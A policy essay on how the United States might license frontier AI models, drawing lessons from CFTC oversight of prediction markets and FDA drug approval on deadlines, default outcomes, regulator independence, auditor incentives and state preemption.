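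In an emergency, the most important word would be "imminent". The government could suspend a model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the July text defines as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Any model that poses a catastrophic risk poses it at present, so on a literal reading "imminent" adds nothing. Courts usually assume that every word in a statute has some effect, so a developer's lawyers would argue that the disaster itself must be close.

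Like the Special Rule, the July text contains a faulty cross-reference. It refers to its own definitions by letter, as in "subsection (l) of section 2", although they are numbered. Readers can find the right definition by counting through the alphabet, so the error should do little harm.

### How courts would read the statute

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled its 1984 *Chevron* decision and ended judges' deference to agencies on the meaning of ambiguous statutes. This left Judge Cobb to interpret the Special Rule herself.

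After *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly tell an agency to define a term or fill in details, and judges then check that the agency stayed within those instructions and reasoned properly. Judges also still defer to an agency's findings of fact.

A court would therefore defer to the regulator more on some questions under the July FRONTIER Act than on others. The bill requires the regulator to write criteria for when a change to a model is a "substantial modification", so those criteria would probably stand. It does not expressly let anyone define "imminent", so a judge would decide what the word means, possibly within days of an emergency order. Whether a model can break into a power company's network is a question of fact, and the judge would mostly rely on the regulator's tests.

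Anthropic's leaked draft would remove that last advantage, because the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the independent evaluators. *Loper Bright* does not require courts to do this. A judge who had never tested a model would have to choose between rival experts' accounts of what it can do. The D.C. Circuit let Kalshi's election contracts trade in 2024 because the CFTC could not prove harm from a market that had barely opened, and a regulator trying to block a model's release would have the same difficulty proving harm.

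Congress can avoid much of this trouble by defining the main terms in the law and expressly directing a named official to update those that will become outdated, whether by broadening or narrowing them. It should also state the licensing power plainly. Under the major questions doctrine, which helped Nevada beat Kalshi in the Ninth Circuit, a regulator that tried to base a licensing requirement on an older law would have a weak legal case.

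### Sales during a review

Crypto.com could refuse to suspend its Super Bowl contract because no statute required it to. The FRONTIER Act would give the government more power. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after a preliminary determination, usually with notice and a chance for the developer to fix the problem. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. Representative Lieu's kill switch bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

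The expiry dates restore the old default, since the model can return to the market if officials have not finished their written finding by day 45, even though no one has decided that it is safe. An order that lasted until the regulator ruled would protect the public better, and a right to a quick hearing would keep it fair to the developer.

The lesson applies most strongly to published weights, which no one can recall. For a model that the developer hosts, a limited release is a reasonable middle course. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress quotes OpenAI's announcement that it was starting with "a small group of trusted partners". By 8 July, about two weeks later, Axios had reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

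A standstill also has to cover use inside the company, because some of the models involved in the summer's incidents were unreleased. The SAFE AI Act would require government testing before both internal and external use, according to Hashim and colleagues.

### Deadlines

Under its new rule, the CFTC has 10 days to open a review and 90 more to finish it. If a lab released four major models a year, or one about every 91 days, a 90-day review of each model would end just as the next was ready. The public would always be one model behind, and the model under review might already fix a safety flaw in the one people were using.

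The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators could do much of the testing during training, leaving only the final checks for the end. Writing the rules can't be sped up in the same way. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the act would require regulations on safety frameworks, licensing the verifiers and what counts as a substantial modification within 180 days, along with confidential channels for incident reports. A change to the thresholds would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication, by which time the same lab would have released about two more models.

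So the CFTC's 90-day review period is a poor guide for AI, but the CFTC's experience still shows that a licensing law must state what happens when the time runs out.

### One model, two procedures

Suppose a company finishes a model and files its papers on day 0. On day 60, government testers discover that a certain kind of prompt gets round the model's safeguards and lets a criminal use it to break into company networks. One possible law requires approval before release, with a target of 90 days. Another copies the CFTC's 2026 timetable for self-certified contracts.

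| Day | Approval before release | Self-certification with a later veto |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company submits its test results | The company certifies that the model complies |
| 1 | Only the company and the testers can use the model | **The public can use the model** |
| 11 | The review continues | Last day to open a review; the regulator must name the danger it suspects |
| 60 | Testers find the flaw | Testers find the flaw, but the model stays on sale |
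| 90 | The regulator refuses approval and gives its reasons | The review continues |
| 101 | The company works on a fix | Last day for an order; the regulator must have shown that the model is too dangerous |
| 120 | Testers confirm the fix, and **the public can use the model** | The flawed version is off the market if the regulator met both deadlines |

Under the approval law, the model stays off the market while the regulator decides, and the regulator doesn't have to prove anything to keep it off during that time. To refuse approval, the regulator needs reasons that would hold up in court, and a demonstrated break-in is a good reason.

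Under the other law, the regulator has to identify the danger by day 11, seven weeks before the testers find it. If it doesn't, it loses the veto, and the flawed model stays on sale unless some other law applies. Even a regulator that suspected the right danger from the start might leave the model in public use for 100 days. A power to suspend the model when the testers found the flaw would cut that to 59 days. If the company had published the weights on day 1, neither the veto nor the suspension would achieve much.

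Requiring approval would delay a safe model by 89 days, because the public would get it on day 90 instead of day 1. If labs release 20 major models a year and one of them is dangerous, approval would delay the 19 safe ones by a total of 1,691 days and spare the public 100 days of the dangerous one. This is worthwhile only if a day of the dangerous model does at least 17 times as much harm as a day without a safe one. That is probably true of a model that can attack hospitals or power grids, but it isn't true of one that sometimes gives bad tax advice, so the licence should cover only models with the most serious capabilities.

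### Drug approval

American drug law has tried both approval and denial as the default when the regulator does not act. Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938 after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people. The act required a company to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug, but let it start selling after 60 days if the agency did not object.

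In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each time this kept it from taking effect. Late in 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, some 5,000 of them in West Germany. The United States had about three times West Germany's population, so similar use might have harmed about 15,000 American children, but the FDA counted 17.

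Kelsey's work shows that a determined official can stop a dangerous product even when the law allows its sale unless the regulator objects, but the outcome depended on her. Congress changed that default in 1962, and since then new drugs have needed the FDA's approval before going on sale.

Some of the American cases happened because Merrell had given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets as an "investigational" drug while its application was pending. The FRONTIER Act's July text leaves a similar gap, because it does not count a model as deployed if the developer gives it to others mainly to develop or evaluate it. Researchers need that exemption, but without a limit on how many people can receive the model, a company could call a very wide release a test.

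Strict drug approval has also led to deaths. William Wardell, a pharmacologist who popularised the phrase "drug lag", estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could have saved about 10,000 Americans a year. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the 1970s, but safer drugs of the same type also reached Americans late.

Approval doesn't catch every harm either. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. A licensing law for AI would therefore need to require monitoring after release.

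One drawback of approval, delay, would be more serious for AI models than for drugs. A new drug may sell for decades, so the FDA's usual ten-month review takes up a small part of its life. A frontier model may be its maker's best for only a few months, less time than that review would take.

### Does refusal by silence block useful products?

The best objection to a default of refusal is that nobody has to justify the delay. An official who approves a harmful product may end up testifying before Congress, while one who delays a useful product faces little criticism, because the people it would have helped rarely know about it. For AI, delay could hold back medical research and tools for repairing the security flaws that worry the regulator.

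Drug approval suggests that a licensing law for AI should speed up reviews while keeping products off the market until they are approved. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for target dates for its decisions. The Government Accountability Office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. A drug still stays off the market if the agency misses its date. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

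Target dates may also lead regulators to rush approvals. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the analysis. If the finding is right, hurried approvals are a risk even when a missed deadline doesn't lead to automatic approval, and an AI regulator would need enough staff to meet its dates without rushing.

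An AI law could also set a default between full approval and refusal. If the regulator missed its deadline, the developer could offer a hosted model to a limited group of vetted customers, with close monitoring, until the regulator decided. The developer would have to wait for that decision before publishing the model's weights, but could sue over the delay in the meantime. These measures would help if the regulator was merely slow, but much less if it was delaying on purpose to punish a company or favour its rival.

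## Who should hold the power to license AI?

Clear definitions and deadlines do little to stop a regulator from delaying one company's licence to help another. That depends largely on who runs the regulator and who can overrule it. All three main bills in Congress would give the licensing or blocking power to the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire. The usual American alternative is a commission of several members from both parties, like the CFTC.

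### How five commissioners became one

In September 2023 the CFTC found that election contracts involve gaming. In June 2026, 17 months after a new president took office, it proposed a definition of gaming that leaves them out. Congress did not amend the Special Rule in between.

Congress tried to prevent such swings by allowing no more than three of the five commissioners to come from one party. But nothing forces a president to fill the other seats, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Wall Street Regulators Set to Enter Rare GOP-Only Era* (2025) pointed out. A single commissioner can still write rules because the Commodity Exchange Act lets the remaining commissioners keep their full powers when seats are vacant, and the CFTC has no quorum requirement, according to Katten's *Can There be Only One*. When Democrats on the House Agriculture Committee objected in April 2026, Michael Selig replied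 that rulemaking could not "slow down" while four seats were empty, according to Washington Examiner's *CFTC Chairman Michael Selig vows to continue financial rulemaking despite vacancies* (2026).

A law creating an AI commission could require at least three members for any decision. The National Labor Relations Board has such a rule. When the board shrank to two members in 2008, those two kept deciding cases. The Supreme Court held in 2010 that they had lacked the power to do so, which put nearly 600 decisions in doubt.

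Requiring a minimum number of commissioners also lets a president shut an agency down by leaving its seats empty. If AI models needed approval before release, an empty commission would halt new releases, and developers would press hard for appointments. But if models could go on sale unless the commission objected, developers would benefit from the vacancies, and few people with money would have a reason to get them filled.

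Congress can no longer protect most commissioners from being fired. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, because they exercise executive power. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) predicts that the Federal Reserve will be an exception because of its unusual history. An AI regulator that wrote rules and issued licences would not have that history.

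A commission with all its seats filled would still produce dissents. They rarely change a vote, and Bloomberg Government cites a study in which dissenting votes at the Securities and Exchange Commission came from the same party 97 percent of the time. But a partisan dissent can be right, as Summer Mersinger's was on the meaning of gaming. Dissents are a modest benefit, and to get them Congress would need to require a minimum number of members and prompt appointments.

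### The Commerce Department

A department can act quickly. One secretary can issue an emergency order in an afternoon, and it is clear who is responsible for it. But the Commerce Department also promotes American business, including AI sales abroad. Congress has separated promotion from regulation before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

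Federal AI policy has already changed direction faster than the CFTC did. The Biden administration set up CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and redirected it towards helping industry. In March 2026 the White House told Congress in a framework to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. By October the White House had its own Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). In early December, nine months after the White House had opposed a new regulator and under the same president, the force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

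Other departments could do the testing. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would assign it to the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that the department would also have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency. Putting the testing there would bring in people used to handling dangerous secrets, but the Energy Secretary answers to the president too.

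The president will be able to remove the top official wherever the regulator sits, so the protection has to come from procedure. The Food and Drug Administration is part of a Cabinet department, and the president can dismiss its single head. But its career reviewers decide most drug applications, and one of them, Frances Kelsey, held up thalidomide.

An AI law could require the government's testers to publish their findings, without the dangerous details, before the secretary rules on a model. A secretary who overruled them would have to explain why, and a court could check the explanation. The CFTC had no such rules in 2021, when its staff drafted an order to prohibit ErisX's football contracts. The public learned of the draft only because a commissioner who disagreed with it mentioned it.

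### Who can test a model

The companies know far more about their models than any government. They can test a model throughout its training, they know what data went into it, and they have much more computing power. But governments can compare models from rival labs, and they hold secrets that a company needs but is not allowed to see. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration to find out what information its models contained about nuclear weapons, because so much of the subject is classified.

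Britain has built a larger public team than the United States. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has more than 100 technical staff, but it cannot legally require companies to hand over a model, so it depends on their cooperation. Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million for 2024. The Great American AI Act, a House draft of June 2026, would raise that to $100 million, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

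The regulator would need only about fifty evaluators. If it reviewed 20 major models a year and spent 90 days on each, about five reviews would be under way at any time, each with ten evaluators. Recruiting them is the harder part, because the five or so labs that the regulator would supervise want the same people and pay far more.

Several proposals rely on private testers instead. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that under the June draft, CAISI's director would license "independent verification organizations". Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes such verifiers, argues in a statement on Capitol Releases that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI but a competitive market of verifiers could. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that this industry would have to be built from scratch, and that with so few labs, government testing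 might be faster and more independent.

Competition among verifiers helps the public only if they compete to be accurate. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let labs pay their own evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A lab could not pay a bonus for a clean report under that rule, but it could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year.

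There is good evidence that it matters who chooses and pays auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund. Other inspectors checked some of the auditors' readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. An AI law could copy nearly all of this, although random assignment would matter less with only five labs and a few qualified auditing firms.

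The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 can show whether a company ran the tests promised in its safety framework and acted on the results. This is useful because outsiders currently have to take the companies' word for both. But a company can pass such an audit by following a weak framework, and a lab that releases four major models a year may have replaced most of the models that an annual audit examines.

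Examiners stationed inside AI companies would see more. Schiff wrote in his newsletter, *Schiff Notes*, that independent monitors inside the companies were one of the most promising ideas he had heard. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes examiners like those who work inside nuclear plants, and notes that the Pentagon also stations staff in weapons factories. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors between plants because people who spend years in a company's offices tend to adopt its point of view, and an AI regulator should rotate its examiners for the same reason.

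### Lobbying, elections and jobs

AI companies spend more on politics than the prediction markets do. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed about $3 million of federal lobbying in 2025, up from $1.76 million and $720,000 respectively in 2024. Meta, which also lobbies on many issues besides AI, disclosed about $26 million.

The election money is much larger. Leading the Future, a super PAC, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single national policy in place of state rules, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. According to a Transformer article summarised by Hashim and colleagues, spending on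 the 2028 election is likely to far exceed what the industry spent on the 2026 midterms.

Staff also move between AI companies and the government. Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, joined Anthropic in 2025. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Similarly, Mersinger left the CFTC to lead a cryptocurrency trade group, and Caroline Pham left it for a cryptocurrency payments company.

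A long ban on joining an AI developer after government service would deter the people the regulator most needs, because AI developers are the main employers in the field. Barring evaluators from reviewing their former employer's models would limit the regulator much less, since those evaluators could still review the models of all the other labs.

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about these channels of influence for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. These are informed opinions about what might happen, and the study does not measure how often capture occurs.

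Events since then fit the experts' fears only partly. Congress has passed no frontier AI law, which suits companies that want none. But the proposed bills became stricter in 2026 while the industry's spending grew, and the three main ones would not override state laws, which is the opposite of what Leading the Future wanted. As with event contracts, the industry's spending is easier to document than its effect.

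### Would a licence protect the big companies?

The industry is divided about licensing, and some companies have changed position. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". Andreessen Horowitz has opposed licensing throughout. In late 2026, Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman published a new call for standards, to ensure that people "remain in control of the future".

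Critics suspect that the large labs would welcome a licence because smaller rivals could not afford one. If an application cost $20 million, it would add 2 percent to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train, but 20 percent to one that took $100 million. A threshold based on capability or spending would exempt most small companies, and a regulator could cut fees for the rest. A smaller company whose model could attack a power grid should still have to apply.

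Licences protect incumbents most reliably when incumbents issue them. In North Carolina, practising dentists dominated the board that licensed dentists, and the board tried to drive cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the state. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the board was not immune from antitrust law. Developers should therefore advise an AI regulator but not vote on their competitors' models.

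Polymarket got its CFTC licence to offer event contracts by buying QCX for $112 million. Only a latecomer with enough money could get a licence this way. An AI developer's licence should lapse when the company changes hands, so that the regulator can examine the new owner.

### State laws

Serious attempts to override state AI laws began in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Republican leaders failed to get an override into the annual defence bill, and President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

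The House draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Bullock called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because of the override. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. By December the three main bills left stronger state laws in force, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", and its Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards.

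Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a Cato Institute article, that a federal law must override state rules because a patchwork of them is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Some differences between state rules cost developers little. A developer who reports an incident within New York's 72 hours can send California the same report well before its deadline. Conflicting rules on training are a more serious problem, because a developer trains one model for the whole country. If California forbade a training method, customers in Texas would also lose access to models trained that way.

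Rules on use are different because a company that hosts its model can block customers by location, as sportsbooks do. There is therefore a reasonable argument for federal control of training and state control of use, which is roughly how the June draft divided them. The draft's weakness was its timing. If a law overrode state rules for three years from the day it passed, and its own requirements took 18 months to begin, as most of those in the SAFE AI Act would, neither the state rules nor the new federal requirements would apply for the first half of that period.

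State law also insures against a federal regulator that stops working. In 2025 the CFTC issued no decision on sports contracts, but Nevada and New Jersey ordered Kalshi to stop offering them. Courts are still deciding whether the states had the power to do so, because Congress never said plainly how the CFTC's "exclusive jurisdiction" affects state gambling law.

A federal AI licence that did not address state law would lead to the same fight. A developer whose model the Commerce Department had approved would argue that no state could restrict it, and a state would reply that federal approval was only a minimum. Two Supreme Court cases on FDA-approved products show how much a clause on state law matters. In 2008 the Court held that a man injured by a burst catheter could not sue its maker under state law, because the statute on medical devices expressly overrides state requirements that differ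 from the federal ones. The statute on prescription drugs has no such clause, and the following year the Court let a musician who had lost an arm to a badly injected drug keep her award, although the FDA had approved the drug's label.

"Stronger state laws survive" also leaves open whether a state may ban a model that the federal regulator has approved, or only require more tests and reports from its developer. If Congress wants states to have a veto, it should write that into the law. The law should also specify whether a federal licence is a defence when someone harmed by a model sues.

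### Should an election change the rules?

Chief Justice John Roberts made a respectable case against restraining political control in *Slaughter*. He wrote that officials who use the president's power must be removable, because only then are they accountable to the president, and the president to the people. On that view, nothing went wrong when the CFTC reversed its position, because voters chose a new president, who chose new commissioners, who took a different view of betting. The old commission was hardly neutral either. It banned Kalshi's election contracts with three votes out of five, and a judge found that it had misread the statute. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch's remark that faith in neutral technical experts soon began to look "quaint".

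People who want stricter AI rules should take this argument seriously. According to Hashim and colleagues, a Transformer poll found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. A president elected to do that would struggle if an earlier one had filled the regulator with AI enthusiasts whom nobody could remove.

But accountability requires somebody to make a decision. When the CFTC let sports contracts trade in 2025, no official approved them, so voters who disliked the result could not hold anyone responsible for approving them. The CFTC's 2026 rule is much easier to defend on democratic grounds, because Selig signed it and gave reasons that a court can examine. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that an agency may reverse a policy if it admits the change and gives good reasons, and that it need not prove the new policy is better. An AI law that required a signed decision on each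 model would leave an elected government free to change course, but would make it do so in public.

Some decisions also bind the next government. A new CFTC could close the sports markets, at some cost to traders and exchanges, and a new president could withdraw approval from a model that runs on its developer's computers. But a new administration could not recall model weights that an earlier one had allowed a company to publish. Anyone who thinks voters should be able to change their minds has a reason to make permission to publish weights harder to get than other approvals, perhaps by requiring Congress itself to set the standard.
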